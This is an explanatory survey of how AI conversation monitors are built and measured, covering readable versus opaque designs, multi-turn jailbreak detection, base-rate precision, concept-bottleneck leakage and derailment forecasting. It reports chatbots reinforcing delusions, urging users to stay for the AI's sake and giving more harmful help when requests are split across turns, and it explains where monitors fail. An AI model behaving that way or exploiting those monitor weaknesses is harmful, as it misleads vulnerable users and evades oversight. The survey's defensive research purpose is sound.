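# Interpretable and opaque monitors of AI conversations

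## What conversation monitors are and what it means to be able to read one

A conversation monitor is a program that reads exchanges between people and an AI chat system and flags those that may involve misuse or harm. A flag may block a reply, send the exchange to a human reviewer or add to a count. Many monitors assess one message at a time, while a conversation-level monitor assesses a whole conversation, or as much of it as has taken place. A monitor is interpretable if a person can check what its features mean and read the rule that combines them into a decision. Nobody can trace an opaque monitor's decisions to such features or rules. Many monitors now in use have both interpretable and opaque parts.

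*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) defines the task formally. A conversation is a sequence of turns, each with a role (user or assistant) and a text. The monitor estimates the probability that the conversation belongs to the harmful class and flags it if that probability reaches a chosen threshold. Repeating the estimate after every turn gives a running score, so the operator can step in before the conversation ends.

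### Harms that no single message shows

A student asking for help with coursework might mention, over a long conversation, that they sleep badly, eat little and have missed classes. These remarks are alarming only when taken together. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how AI models handle such cases in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*. With three community mental health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, all built on the same everyday conversation. The user's five signs of distress appeared either together in the 21st message or scattered over the messages before it. Four of the six models (Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) responded as the support workers thought right in 26% to 59% of conversations when the signs came together, but in only 3% to 6% when they were scattered.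 The other two, both Claude models, did so in 68% to 97% of conversations when the signs came together and 59% to 87% when they were scattered. The experiment tested chat systems, not monitors, but a monitor that scores messages one by one has to judge the same material with less context.

Practitioners in these fields already judge signs together. Peart and colleagues cite a British checklist for domestic abuse on which 14 or more "yes" answers would normally send a case to a meeting of several agencies. They also cite six reviews of domestic homicides in which practitioners said they might have assessed the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments side by side.

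Misuse can also be spread across several messages. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) compares a harmful request made in one message with the same request split across a simulated conversation. All three assistants tested gave far more harmful help when it was split. A picture story can be hateful even when each panel is innocent on its own, so *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) recommends that providers keep the user's inputs in order and judge their accumulated meaning before generating the next image.

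The AI's conduct may also change as a conversation goes on. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behavior, includes 229 real conversations in which such behavior appeared only at a later turn. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In conversations where the AI risked distorting the user's view of reality, most of the patterns the study found grew worse over the conversation, often because the user kept building on the AI's agreement.

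In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for such accumulation in 705 conversations that featured delusions. After the AI had shown a worrying behavior once, it showed the same behavior in its next reply at 3.6 to 7.3 times the behavior's overall rate. These ratios alone don't show escalation, because they would also be high if some conversations were full of a behavior and others had none of it, even if nothing got worse within any conversation.

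### Monitoring the user and monitoring the AI

Some monitors look at what the user does, such as trying to misuse the system or showing signs of being in danger, and others look at what the AI does. The two kinds are easy to confuse because both read the same transcripts, but they differ in what counts as a correct flag. A jailbreak, for example, is an attempt to make a model produce what its safeguards forbid. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers* notes that some jailbreak datasets mark a conversation as positive if the user tried, and others only if the assistant complied. A monitor trained to detect attempts will flag conversations in which the assistant refused, and those flags are mistakes under the second definition.

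Akpinar and colleagues, at Microsoft, chose to monitor only the AI's behavior. Whether a reply harms someone depends on that person's circumstances, which are mostly missing from the transcript, and a single affectionate or flattering reply may be benign. They therefore detect eight AI behaviors that could plausibly lead to harm, including claiming to be conscious, presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships, and asking the user to stay for the AI's sake. The developer can change these behaviors directly, and labelling replies exposes less of what users wrote. Akpinar and colleagues warn against treating a detection as evidence that a particular user was harmed.

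A monitor that looks only at the AI's replies can miss failures. Those that Peart and colleagues recorded were often failures to respond to something the user had said, and a helpful recipe looks the same whether or not the person asking for it has just hinted at abuse. Sharma and colleagues rated both sides of the conversation. They recorded the AI's effect on beliefs, values and actions, as well as the user's vulnerability, attachment, dependence and tendency to treat the AI as an authority. The risk mostly rose with each of these user factors. Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, propose instead to watch readable signals pooled over many interactions, such as a sudden jump in output, without profiling users. Their proposal is conceptual and has no data, and a reviewer could not tell from a pooled signal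 which person needs help.

### Three questions about readability

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished several meanings of "interpretable" that researchers had been confusing. One is that a person could work through the model's whole calculation in reasonable time. Another is that each input and parameter has an intuitive explanation. A model can have either property without the other, and Lipton concluded that a linear model, which only adds up weighted inputs, is not automatically more interpretable than a neural network.

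For a conversation monitor, this suggests asking whether its inputs have meanings that a person can check against the transcript, and whether a person can read the rule that combines them. The conversation also has to be turned into input values, so a third question is whether those values come from counting, human raters, or another model. The table applies these questions to five common designs.

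| Design | Do the inputs have checkable meanings? | Can a person read the combining rule? | Where do the input values come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts with a linear rule | Yes, each input is a word or phrase | One weight at a time, but rarely as a whole, since there may be thousands | Counting |
| Human ratings with a decision tree | Yes, as far as raters agree on what a trait means | Yes, if the tree is small | Human raters |
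| LLM judge filling in a codebook | Yes, each label has a written definition | Yes, if a fixed rule combines the labels; no, if the LLM also gives the verdict | Another model |
| Linear activation probe | No, the inputs are unnamed internal numbers | As arithmetic only, since the weights attach to nothing nameable | The chat model's internal states |
| Fine-tuned language model | The text is readable, the features formed from it are not | No | Learned inside the model |

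Word counts are the most mechanical of these, and anyone can verify that a word occurs four times. But the weights are harder to interpret than they look, because each depends on the model's other inputs. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the inputs also include a patient's age and immune status.

A codebook is a list of named behaviors with definitions and examples, and an LLM judge is a large language model prompted with written criteria like these. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) describes a clear example of this design, in which the LLM answers a list of yes-or-no questions about a text and a logistic regression combines the answers into a weighted sum and converts it to a probability. A reviewer can reread the text and dispute any answer, but no one can read how the LLM arrived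 at it.

That gap matters because LLM judges do not always apply the written criteria. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews studies in which judges relied on their own interpretation of a criterion, and *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) adds that explaining single decisions does not show what policy a judge follows overall. The result can also depend on how the question is worded. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three LLM judges read explanations of why a request had been denied. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and those ratings were barely better than chance at identifying the faithful explanations. But one of the judges was nearly perfect at saying whether changing the facts named in an explanation would get the request allowed. A codebook entry that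 asks about something definite is probably more useful than one that asks for an overall impression.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical states. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes a typical method, though it uses the method to guess which dataset a conversation came from, not to find harm. The researchers pass a conversation through a language model, usually with each assistant reply replaced by a placeholder, and take the internal numbers at one layer. They either average these numbers over the whole text or use only those at its end, then train a linear classifier on the result. This classifier is as simple as one that uses word counts, but its inputs have no names. The same is true of the linear classifiers of Akpinar and colleagues, which use a commercial text-embedding model to turn each reply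 into 3,072 numbers. In its work on Gemini, Google examines whether simply prompting a general language model detects misuse better than a probe does.

### The bottleneck, and labels that explain nothing

Some designs make the verdict depend only on the named features. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this idea its usual form. One function, g, turns the input x into a list of named features, and a second function, f, turns that list into the verdict, f(g(x)), so x can affect the verdict only through those features. The paper's main example was grading arthritis from knee x-rays. If the model mistakes a smudge for a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that value and see how the grade changes.

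A monitor may print labels next to its verdict without having this property. Koh and colleagues describe a model that uses the input to predict the features and the verdict separately, so editing a feature doesn't change the verdict. In a related design, the verdict depends on both the features and the raw input, which reaches it through what they call a side channel. An LLM asked for labels and a verdict in one reply is close to this second case, because it still has the full conversation when it writes the verdict. It may report "isolation: yes, threats: no, harmful: yes" when it reached "harmful" because of something that none of the labels mention.

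Even a genuine bottleneck can leak if its features are graded scores rather than plain yes-or-no values, because training may pack extra information into the scores. The verdict then relies partly on that information, as *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) explains, and the people overseeing the model lose sight of its reasoning to the same degree. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of leakage as a feature's score carrying more information about the outcome than the feature's true value does. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) uses a practical test that would also suit a monitor, which is to set the feature values to their correct ones, then to wrong ones, and measure how much the verdict changes. If it hardly changes, the decision depends mostly on something other than those values.

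*In Defense of Information Leakage* reports that accuracy may drop substantially when a model with a bypass has to work from the bottleneck of named features alone. One would expect this drop if the named features miss something important.

### Measuring a monitor when harm is rare

Recall is the share of harmful conversations that a monitor flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and F1 is an average of the two that stays low if either is low. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the monitor flags. A monitor can have a low false positive rate even if most of its flags are wrong.

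Suppose a company handles 1,000,000 conversations and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall catches 900. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags 999 of the 999,000 harmless conversations, and its precision is 900 out of 1,899, or 47%. If the false positive rate is 1%, there are 9,990 false flags and precision falls to 8%. Reviewers would then read about eleven harmless conversations for each harmful one. Accuracy is a poor measure of these differences because even a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

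The assumed rate of harm is realistic. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting reality, such as an AI confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, the better of the two monitors above would have a precision of about 41%. The 0.076% figure comes from an LLM judge, and with events this rare, the judge's false positives could account for a good part of the count. They report that over 95% of the judge's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a judge that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

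AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. It is convenient for comparing monitors because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. But it doesn't depend on how rare harm is, and performance at false positive rates below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to it. Two monitors with nearly the same AUROC can therefore create very different workloads for reviewers.

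One remedy is to use two monitors in sequence. In the cascade that Akpinar and colleagues built, a linear classifier that takes little compute flags candidates, and an LLM judge then confirms or rejects them. On held-out replies with human labels, the cascade's precision was 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the judge alone and 0.76 for the classifier alone. Recall was close to 0.76 for all three. On a sample of ordinary chatbot traffic, the cascade made 97.1% fewer calls to the judge than using the judge on everything would have. The test replies came from prompts designed to provoke the behaviors, so a company should not expect the same precision on its own traffic.

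Monitors become less reliable under distribution shift, when the conversations they are used on differ from those they were built on. On published excerpts from the companion chatbot Replika, the linear classifier's precision was an estimated 38% and the cascade's 76%, both with wide margins of error. The LLM judge flagged 26.7% of the Replika replies for claiming a physical body, and most of those contained role-play stage directions between asterisks. Either the judge detected something the classifiers missed or it treated fiction as literal claims. A named feature is useful here because a person can read the flagged replies and form a view about which explanation is right. The result also raises the question of construct validity, which is whether a feature measures what its name describes. A detector may apply its definition correctly and still measure the wrong thing, and Akpinar and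 colleagues leave open which of their eight behaviors contribute to harm.

When the labels come from people, or from an LLM checked against people, raw agreement can make them look more reliable than they are. If two raters each call 95% of conversations harmless, they will agree 90.5% of the time by chance. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. If these raters agreed on 92% of conversations, their kappa would be only 0.16, which is below the 0.2 to 0.4 range that counts as "fair" by the convention cited in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026).

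### Does a readable monitor have to be a worse one?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, final version 2019), Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that a model must be opaque to be accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offenses had similar error rates. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the results to find and fix faults in the data brought much larger gains.

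The theoretical argument concerns the Rashomon set, the collection of all models that are about as accurate as the best one. When this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that it does under certain conditions, and *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that noisy data tend to favor the existence of one. The argument requires that simple functions can approximate the complex ones well enough, as *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) makes explicit. Credit scoring seems to meet this condition. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) shows a single decision tree that matches the best black boxes, with about 72% accuracy, on a dataset from the credit-scoring agency FICO. Judgments of harm in conversations are also noisy. Peart and colleagues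 cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly.

Rudin also objects to explanations added to an opaque model afterwards. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, but one that matches 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten, and nobody knows in advance which. It may also predict the model's verdicts well from features the model doesn't use. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in American data, so an explanation based on race could mimic a model that never uses race. Rudin proposed that anyone introducing a black box should at least have to report how accurate an interpretable alternative would be.

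The opposing view holds that language is too varied for this to carry over. People can express a threat, a delusion or a cry for help in so many ways that features written in advance will miss most of them. Rudin limits the claim to structured data with "naturally meaningful features", and grants in an appendix that the choice of algorithm does matter for images and speech, which come as raw pixels and sound. A chat transcript is arguably closer to images and speech than to a credit file. The objection also has some historical support. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks trained end to end soon outperformed the early bottleneck models for recognizing faces and animals. Lipton also cautioned against giving up predictive power for transparency without good reason.

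Evidence from text classification is mixed. In *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026), a study of text-message scams, word frequencies beat hand-crafted features by 16 percentage points with the same learning method. Large neural networks did no better than word frequencies when trained on only 2,556 conversations. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) predicts which of two replies changed a person's mind. Predictions were 62.6% accurate with 29 readable features and 63.8% accurate with an older set of 3,205 engineered features, a difference well within the margin of error. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) compares named features scored by an LLM with unnamed numerical representations of the text. Each did better on some datasets, and combining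 them did best on all.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favorable result for readable text classifiers. Its classifier came within about half a percentage point of a fine-tuned language model on four standard tasks, such as sorting reviews and news. But it trailed by one to five points without a correction step that, during training, sets a feature's score to zero whenever the feature belongs to a different class from the right answer. The features may therefore have learned something about the right answer as well as their own meaning, which is the kind of leakage described above. There are also between 208 and 476 features per task, too many for anyone to take in at once.

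If Rudin is right about conversations, a short rule over well-chosen features should perform nearly as well as the best opaque monitor on the same data, and a person should be able to find out why it fails and fix it. We should also find that explanations attached to opaque monitors misdescribe some of the verdicts. If the opposing view is right, learned monitors should pull ahead as training data grow and conversations become more varied, and hand-crafted features should do well only in the setting they were designed for. Neither side has an obvious prediction about monitors in which an LLM fills in the named features. These keep the readable rule and cope with varied wording, but auditing one requires checking the LLM's labels. The two camps also disagree about secrecy. Rudin doubts that hiding a model does much to stop people gaming it, and the design of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers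 is relevant to that question.

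## Predicting when online discussions turn hostile

The longest-running comparisons of theory-grounded features with learned models use discussions between people. The task is to predict, while a discussion is still civil, whether it will turn into a personal attack, which researchers call derailment. Since the prediction has to come before the attack, a monitor must analyze how people ask, disagree and answer, not just look for insults. Theories of politeness and conversation cover these behaviors.

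### Politeness as an early sign

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Conversations Gone Awry*, introduced the task with 1,270 discussions between Wikipedia editors. They used a toxicity classifier to find candidates, then kept the roughly 14% in which all three crowdworkers saw a personal attack in the last comment. They paired each derailed discussion with a civil one from the same talk page, as close in time as possible. Without this pairing, a model could do well just by recognizing subjects such as politics or religion, where attacks are more common.

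The model's input was only the first comment and the first reply. Of its 50 features, 38 record politeness strategies, 19 for each comment. Most of these strategies come from the theory of Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, in which politeness protects a person's "face", the social standing they claim and expect others to honor. Thanks and greetings build rapport, while hedges such as "I don't think" soften a disagreement. Others are signs of directness, such as blunt questions and sentences that begin with "you". A program finds these features by matching grammatical patterns, so a reviewer can point to the words that triggered each one.

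The other 12 features record what type of conversational prompt each comment is. An algorithm grouped phrasings that tend to draw similar replies, and the researchers then examined the six groups and gave them names such as "factual check" and "coordination". These names are the researchers' interpretations, so they need more checking than a count of thank-yous does.

Derailed discussions more often began with direct questions or with "you", while civil ones more often began with greetings, thanks, hedges or a proposal to coordinate work. When the eventual attacker had opened the discussion, the other editor's reply also contained more second-person pronouns than replies in civil discussions did.

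Given a pair of discussions, a logistic regression on the 50 features picked the one that would derail 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same method with 5,000 word features was right 56.7% of the time. Volunteers who read the same opening exchanges reached 72% on a sample of 100 pairs. In the 282 pairs where the attack came after the fourth comment, accuracy rose to 67.4% with the 50 features and fell to chance with the word features. Using theory to choose the features clearly helped here, although 1,270 discussions are very few for learning 5,000 weights.

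### What learned models added

A year later, in *Trouble on the Horizon*, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) enlarged the Wikipedia collection to 4,188 discussions and added 6,842 from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. A ChangeMyView discussion counts as derailed if a moderator removed a comment for being rude or hostile.

CRAFT is a neural network with three parts. The first turns each comment into a list of numbers, the second combines these lists in order into a running summary of the discussion, and the third uses that summary to estimate the probability of an attack. The network first learned to write the next reply in a million unlabelled Wikipedia discussions. Without that step it did no better than guessing, because a few thousand labelled discussions were not enough to learn from.

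CRAFT's first warning came an average of three comments before the attack, and at least three hours before it in more than half of cases. *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022) describes a prototype tool built on CRAFT that updates each Wikipedia discussion's score as comments arrive and keeps a record of past scores. Moderators can see when the estimated risk rose, but have to read the discussion to work out why.

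Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil could not say what CRAFT had learned either. When they shuffled the comments that preceded its first warning in each conversation, about a fifth of the warnings disappeared, so the order of comments made some difference. They could not tell which patterns of order mattered, and they called for more transparent models.

Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, used BERT, an early language model already trained on general text, and improved on CRAFT's F1 by 2.1 points on Wikipedia and 1.2 on Reddit. They trained each model ten times from different random starting points. CRAFT's average F1 on Wikipedia was 66.9, and only its best run came close to the 69.8 first published, so differences of two or three points between single runs mean little. They also estimated that 31.9% of the Reddit discussions contained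 toxic language before the last comment, compared with 0.1% on Wikipedia. Scores on Reddit therefore partly reflect how well a model detects hostility that is already visible.

*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models using the same procedure. The most accurate was Gemma2 9B, an open-weight language model from Google with nine billion parameters, roughly 150 times as many as CRAFT. The table compares its results on Wikipedia with the older ones. Because half of the test discussions derailed, the accuracies in the first two rows can be calculated from the published recall and false positive rates.

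| Monitor, on Wikipedia discussions | Accuracy | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness and prompt types, latest two comments | 60.6% | 41.2% | 61.3 |
| Word features, all comments so far | 60.6% | 58.1% | 66.8 |
| CRAFT, as first published | 66.5% | 44.1% | 69.8 |
| CRAFT, 2025 benchmark | 64.8% | 40.5% | 66.5 |
| Gemma2 9B, 2025 benchmark | 69.2% | 36.9% | 70.9 |

F1 alone makes the politeness features look worse than they are. The word-based monitor beats them on F1 only because it flags 58% of civil discussions, and the two are equally accurate. The politeness features beat guessing by 10.6 points, compared with 19.2 for the best learned model. That gap is meaningful, but smaller than one might expect for a rule written in 2018. The features were designed for opening exchanges rather than the later stages of a discussion, so this isn't a fair test of the best rule a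 person could read.

On an enlarged Reddit collection of 19,578 discussions, learned models improved more. Accuracy rose from 62.8% for CRAFT to 71.0% for Gemma2, and the false positive rate fell from 55.5% to 34.2%. The threshold still mattered, since the six best models lost 1.3 to 3.6 points of accuracy when Tran and colleagues left it at its default. All 13 models are small by current standards, so 71% is unlikely to be the limit for learned monitors.

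None of these monitors could run unattended. If one discussion in a hundred derailed, about 2% of the flags from a monitor with Gemma2's error rates on Reddit would be correct. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil acknowledge that real use would need a stricter threshold, and that the resulting loss of recall might be unacceptable.

Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *Toxicity Ahead*. They had a language model summarize the tone and tensions of a thread on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, and then use that summary to estimate the risk that the thread would turn hostile. A moderator can read the summary and check it against the thread. The method's F1 score was 0.901 on their own 366 threads and up to 0.797 on 308 threads from another collection.

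These figures are not comparable with those in the table. The model received each toxic thread up to the comment just before the first toxic one, so the test did not require it to determine when to raise an alarm. The researchers had also removed 34 threads in which toxicity came without warning, which any forecaster would miss.

### One alarming score or a steady signal

A monitor needs a rule to turn its running scores into one verdict. Most studies use the maximum, so the monitor flags a discussion as soon as any score passes the threshold. Suppose the scores after five comments are 0.2, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. The monitor flags the discussion at the second comment, where the score reaches 0.7. A monitor that uses the mean would not flag it, because the mean is 0.3.

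Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026), in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, argue for the mean because one odd score should not be enough to flag a discussion that then calms down. The maximum also gives longer discussions more chances to cross the threshold. But the mean can miss a late change. For example, scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 average only 0.26. A team that has to step in during a conversation probably needs something close to the maximum, while the mean may suit a team that ranks finished conversations for review.

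Tran and colleagues measure whether the monitor withdraws a warning when a discussion improves, which both rules leave out. Their score is the share of discussions in which it rightly withdrew a warning minus the share in which it wrongly did so. Gemma2 scored +1.8 points with the full context and −4.7 when it could see only the latest comment, even though its accuracy fell by just 2.3 points. Context apparently matters more for recognizing that a quarrel has ended than for predicting that one will break out.

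In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) showed nine volunteers Reddit discussions one comment at a time and let them raise an alert at any point. After some practice, the volunteers were about as accurate as Gemma2 on the same 84 discussions. They raised false alarms in 15.6% of civil discussions, compared with 36.2% for the model, but caught only 55.6% of the discussions that turned hostile. The volunteers raised alerts at a lower average risk, as estimated by the model, than the model did, so they were not simply waiting for more tension. But they seldom raised alerts just before the tension eased.

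Kim and colleagues built a rule that imitates this patience. When the score passes the threshold, a language model writes ten possible next replies, and the monitor withholds its alert if more than seven of them would bring the score back down. The false positive rate fell from 34.3% to 26.7% and recall fell from 76.1% to 68.4%, while accuracy stayed at 70.9%. A stricter threshold without simulated replies, chosen with hindsight on the test data, gave the same false positive rate with 66.8% recall, so the simulated replies added only 1.6 points of recall. An operator can also read the simulated replies and adjust how many calm ones are needed to withhold an alert.

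Politeness theory also described what this learned system was responding to. The real replies that followed contained more accusations addressed to "you" and more confrontational questions when the system went ahead with an alert, and more softening phrases such as "would argue that" when it withheld one. Zhang and colleagues had found much the same contrast in opening exchanges eight years earlier.

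### Speech acts as features

Speech act theory, which goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, is broader than politeness theory. It treats an utterance as an action, such as promising, complaining or threatening. Yuan and colleagues reasoned that a complaint on GitHub and a complaint on Wikipedia share few words but are the same kind of act, so a model based on speech acts should work better on a new site and need fewer labelled examples.

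They listed 50 speech act verbs with definitions, plus a class called "other", and had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b label every sentence in the training discussions. The instructions asked for the act a listener would perceive, so sarcastic agreement counts as disagreement. One of the researchers labelled 85 sentences by hand. Agreement (kappa) between the researcher and the model was 0.53 over the 51 classes, and 0.88 when they merged the classes into five broad categories such as assertions and requests. The broad labels look dependable, but a reviewer should be cautious about specific ones such as "insult". The sample is also small, and the researcher used the model's instructions as a guide.

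The fine distinctions may not matter much for prediction. With 300 training discussions, a shorter list of 18 classes gave nearly the same results on each site. Yuan and colleagues suggest that noise in the labels may lead the model to use speech acts as a compact description of the text rather than as signs of hidden intentions.

Yuan and colleagues built two monitors on the same language model, RoBERTa-Large. The first is trained to forecast derailment and, as a side task, to label speech acts. It makes both predictions from the same internal states, so correcting a speech act would not change its forecast, and it remains opaque. The second forecasts from the sequence of speech act probabilities. This makes it close to a bottleneck, though they acknowledge that information about the raw text can leak through those probabilities. In use, both monitors predict the speech acts instead of getting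 them from gpt-oss-120b, which takes about seven seconds to label each message. The kappa values therefore describe the labels used to train the monitors, and a safety team would still have to check the labels the monitors produce.

The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall. Guessing scores 50 when half of the discussions derail, and 23.3 on the GitHub test set. Yuan and colleagues calculated it from the mean of each discussion's scores and averaged the results over training sets of different sizes.

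When trained and tested on the same site, the side-task monitor scored 66.9 on Wikipedia, 67.9 on Reddit and 66.8 on GitHub, compared with 64.1, 66.7 and 57.2 for the plain language model. Part of the gain came from a network design that handles messages separately. Speech acts added 1.5, 1.0 and 8.4 points over the same design without them. With a fixed threshold, the side-task monitor led the plain model by less than one point of F1 on every site. The monitor that relies mainly on speech acts did worse than the plain model on all three sites.

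Speech acts helped most when training examples were scarce. With 300 training discussions, the side-task monitor scored 66.0 on Wikipedia and the plain model scored 62.3. On GitHub, they scored 65.0 and 52.7. With all 11,802 Reddit training discussions, the plain model was slightly ahead. This fits the view that learned models overtake theory as the amount of data grows. It also means that theory is most useful to a team with a new product and few labelled cases.

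The next table shows what happened when Yuan and colleagues trained a monitor on one site and tested it on another.

| Trained on, tested on | Guessing | Plain language model | Speech acts as a side task | Mainly speech acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit | 50.0 | 61.1 | 62.5 | 59.9 |
| Reddit, Wikipedia | 50.0 | 65.9 | 67.1 | 65.3 |
| Wikipedia, GitHub | 23.3 | 41.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Reddit, GitHub | 23.3 | 42.9 | 48.4 | 53.1 |
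| GitHub, Wikipedia | 50.0 | 59.1 | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| GitHub, Reddit | 50.0 | 56.3 | 57.6 | 56.0 |

GitHub differs most from the other two sites, both in vocabulary and in meaning as a language model represents it. The monitor that relies mainly on speech acts scored 15 and 10 points higher than the plain model when moved to GitHub, but about one point lower when moved between Wikipedia and Reddit. Yuan and colleagues conclude that relying on speech acts helps most when datasets differ most.

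The gains are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The distance between GitHub and Wikipedia is the same in both directions, but the advantage was 15 points in one direction and one point in the other. With only three sites, the effect of distance is hard to separate from the effects of GitHub's other peculiarities. GitHub's test set also contains only about 40 derailed threads.

The result also depends on the aggregation rule. When Yuan and colleagues used the maximum score, both speech act monitors still gained five or six points when moved from Wikipedia to GitHub, but less than one when moved from Reddit. For monitors trained and tested on GitHub, the ranking reversed, with the plain model scoring 62.1 and the side-task monitor 50.8. A company that flags a conversation at the first alarming score would therefore have chosen a different monitor from one that averages the scores.

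### Do theories of human talk apply to talk with AI?

All of these discussions were between people, and even among people a politeness marker doesn't have a fixed meaning. Hedges accompanied civil discussions on Wikipedia, but Imran and colleagues found that elaborate courtesy on GitHub, such as "I'm terribly sorry, but", could mark the point where a thread began to go wrong.

Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, tested whether such features work the same way when one speaker is an AI. They compared 15,881 conversations between people and ChatGPT with 10,784 between two people. They measured four groups of politeness markers and five kinds of moral language in each message, and estimated how each of these nine features related to accommodation, meaning how closely adjacent messages resemble each other in vocabulary, function words, rapport markers and sentiment.

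Two of the nine features had statistically significant effects of opposite sign in the two settings. Softening, which includes hedges, apologies and thanks, was associated with more accommodation between people (a coefficient of +0.303) and with less when ChatGPT did it (−0.470). Language about purity and degradation was associated with less accommodation between people (−0.113) and more with ChatGPT (+0.160). Other features had the same sign in both settings. Giving the other party room to shape the exchange was associated with more accommodation, and appeals to authority with less.

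The study measured accommodation rather than hostility, so its results do not show that hedging by an AI predicts a quarrel. The two collections are also very different. The human pairs chatted about reading material that the organizers had supplied, and their messages averaged about 60 words, while ChatGPT's replies averaged about 1,000. Part of the reversal may come from the measure, because accommodation includes similarity in hedges, thanks and apologies. If ChatGPT hedges constantly and users don't hedge back, the score falls even if the conversation is going well. ChatGPT was also the only AI system in the study.

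An effect that changes sign is a more serious problem for a monitor than one that only weakens. A monitor that learned from human discussions to lower its risk score for softening could rank conversations with an AI in the wrong order. If its weights are readable, a person can at least find the weight for softening and test it on new conversations.

The user's side of the conversation may need the same check. Mitiaeva and Xiao cite earlier research in which people reserved softening language for human partners and addressed AI more directly. A blunt question was one of the clearest warning signs of hostility among Wikipedia editors, but it is an ordinary way to ask a chatbot for something.

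## Detecting misuse of a clinical training chatbot from four rated traits

Readable features can also be defined for a single product rather than drawn from theories of human conversation. Researchers at the University of Cincinnati did this for 2-Sigma, a platform where medical students practise interviewing patients played by a language model. Students ask about symptoms, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. Some also joke, insult the patient or ask it for the answer, and the monitor is meant to detect those messages. It checks the student's messages, not the AI's, and classifies each one separately, so it isn't a conversation-level monitor.

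### Four traits written for one platform

*Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,302 student messages from 158 conversations. Two people labelled each message as a jailbreak or not. The definition of a jailbreak is broader than usual and includes, for example, asking the patient whether there are any clowns in the family. A message counts if the student becomes less professional, relevant or ethical, or drifts from the context, while trying to steer the model toward unsafe, inappropriate or off-task behavior.

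Six annotators also rated every message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behavior and contextual distraction. *LLM-as-a-Fuzzy-Judge* (Zheng, Turner and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same messages, gives the written definitions. Professionalism covers tone, respect and boundaries. Medical relevance covers staying on the case, and ethical behavior covers the patient's safety and consent. Contextual distraction concerns whether a message follows from the conversation so far.

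These definitions overlap. The definition of professionalism repeats much of the one for ethical behavior, including harmful recommendations and neglect of symptoms, and a message that wanders off topic is rated worse on both relevance and distraction. More seriously, the definition of a jailbreak uses the same four qualities as the features, so accurate ratings should predict the label almost by construction. High accuracy on this task is therefore weak evidence that the four traits would detect misuse defined independently of them.

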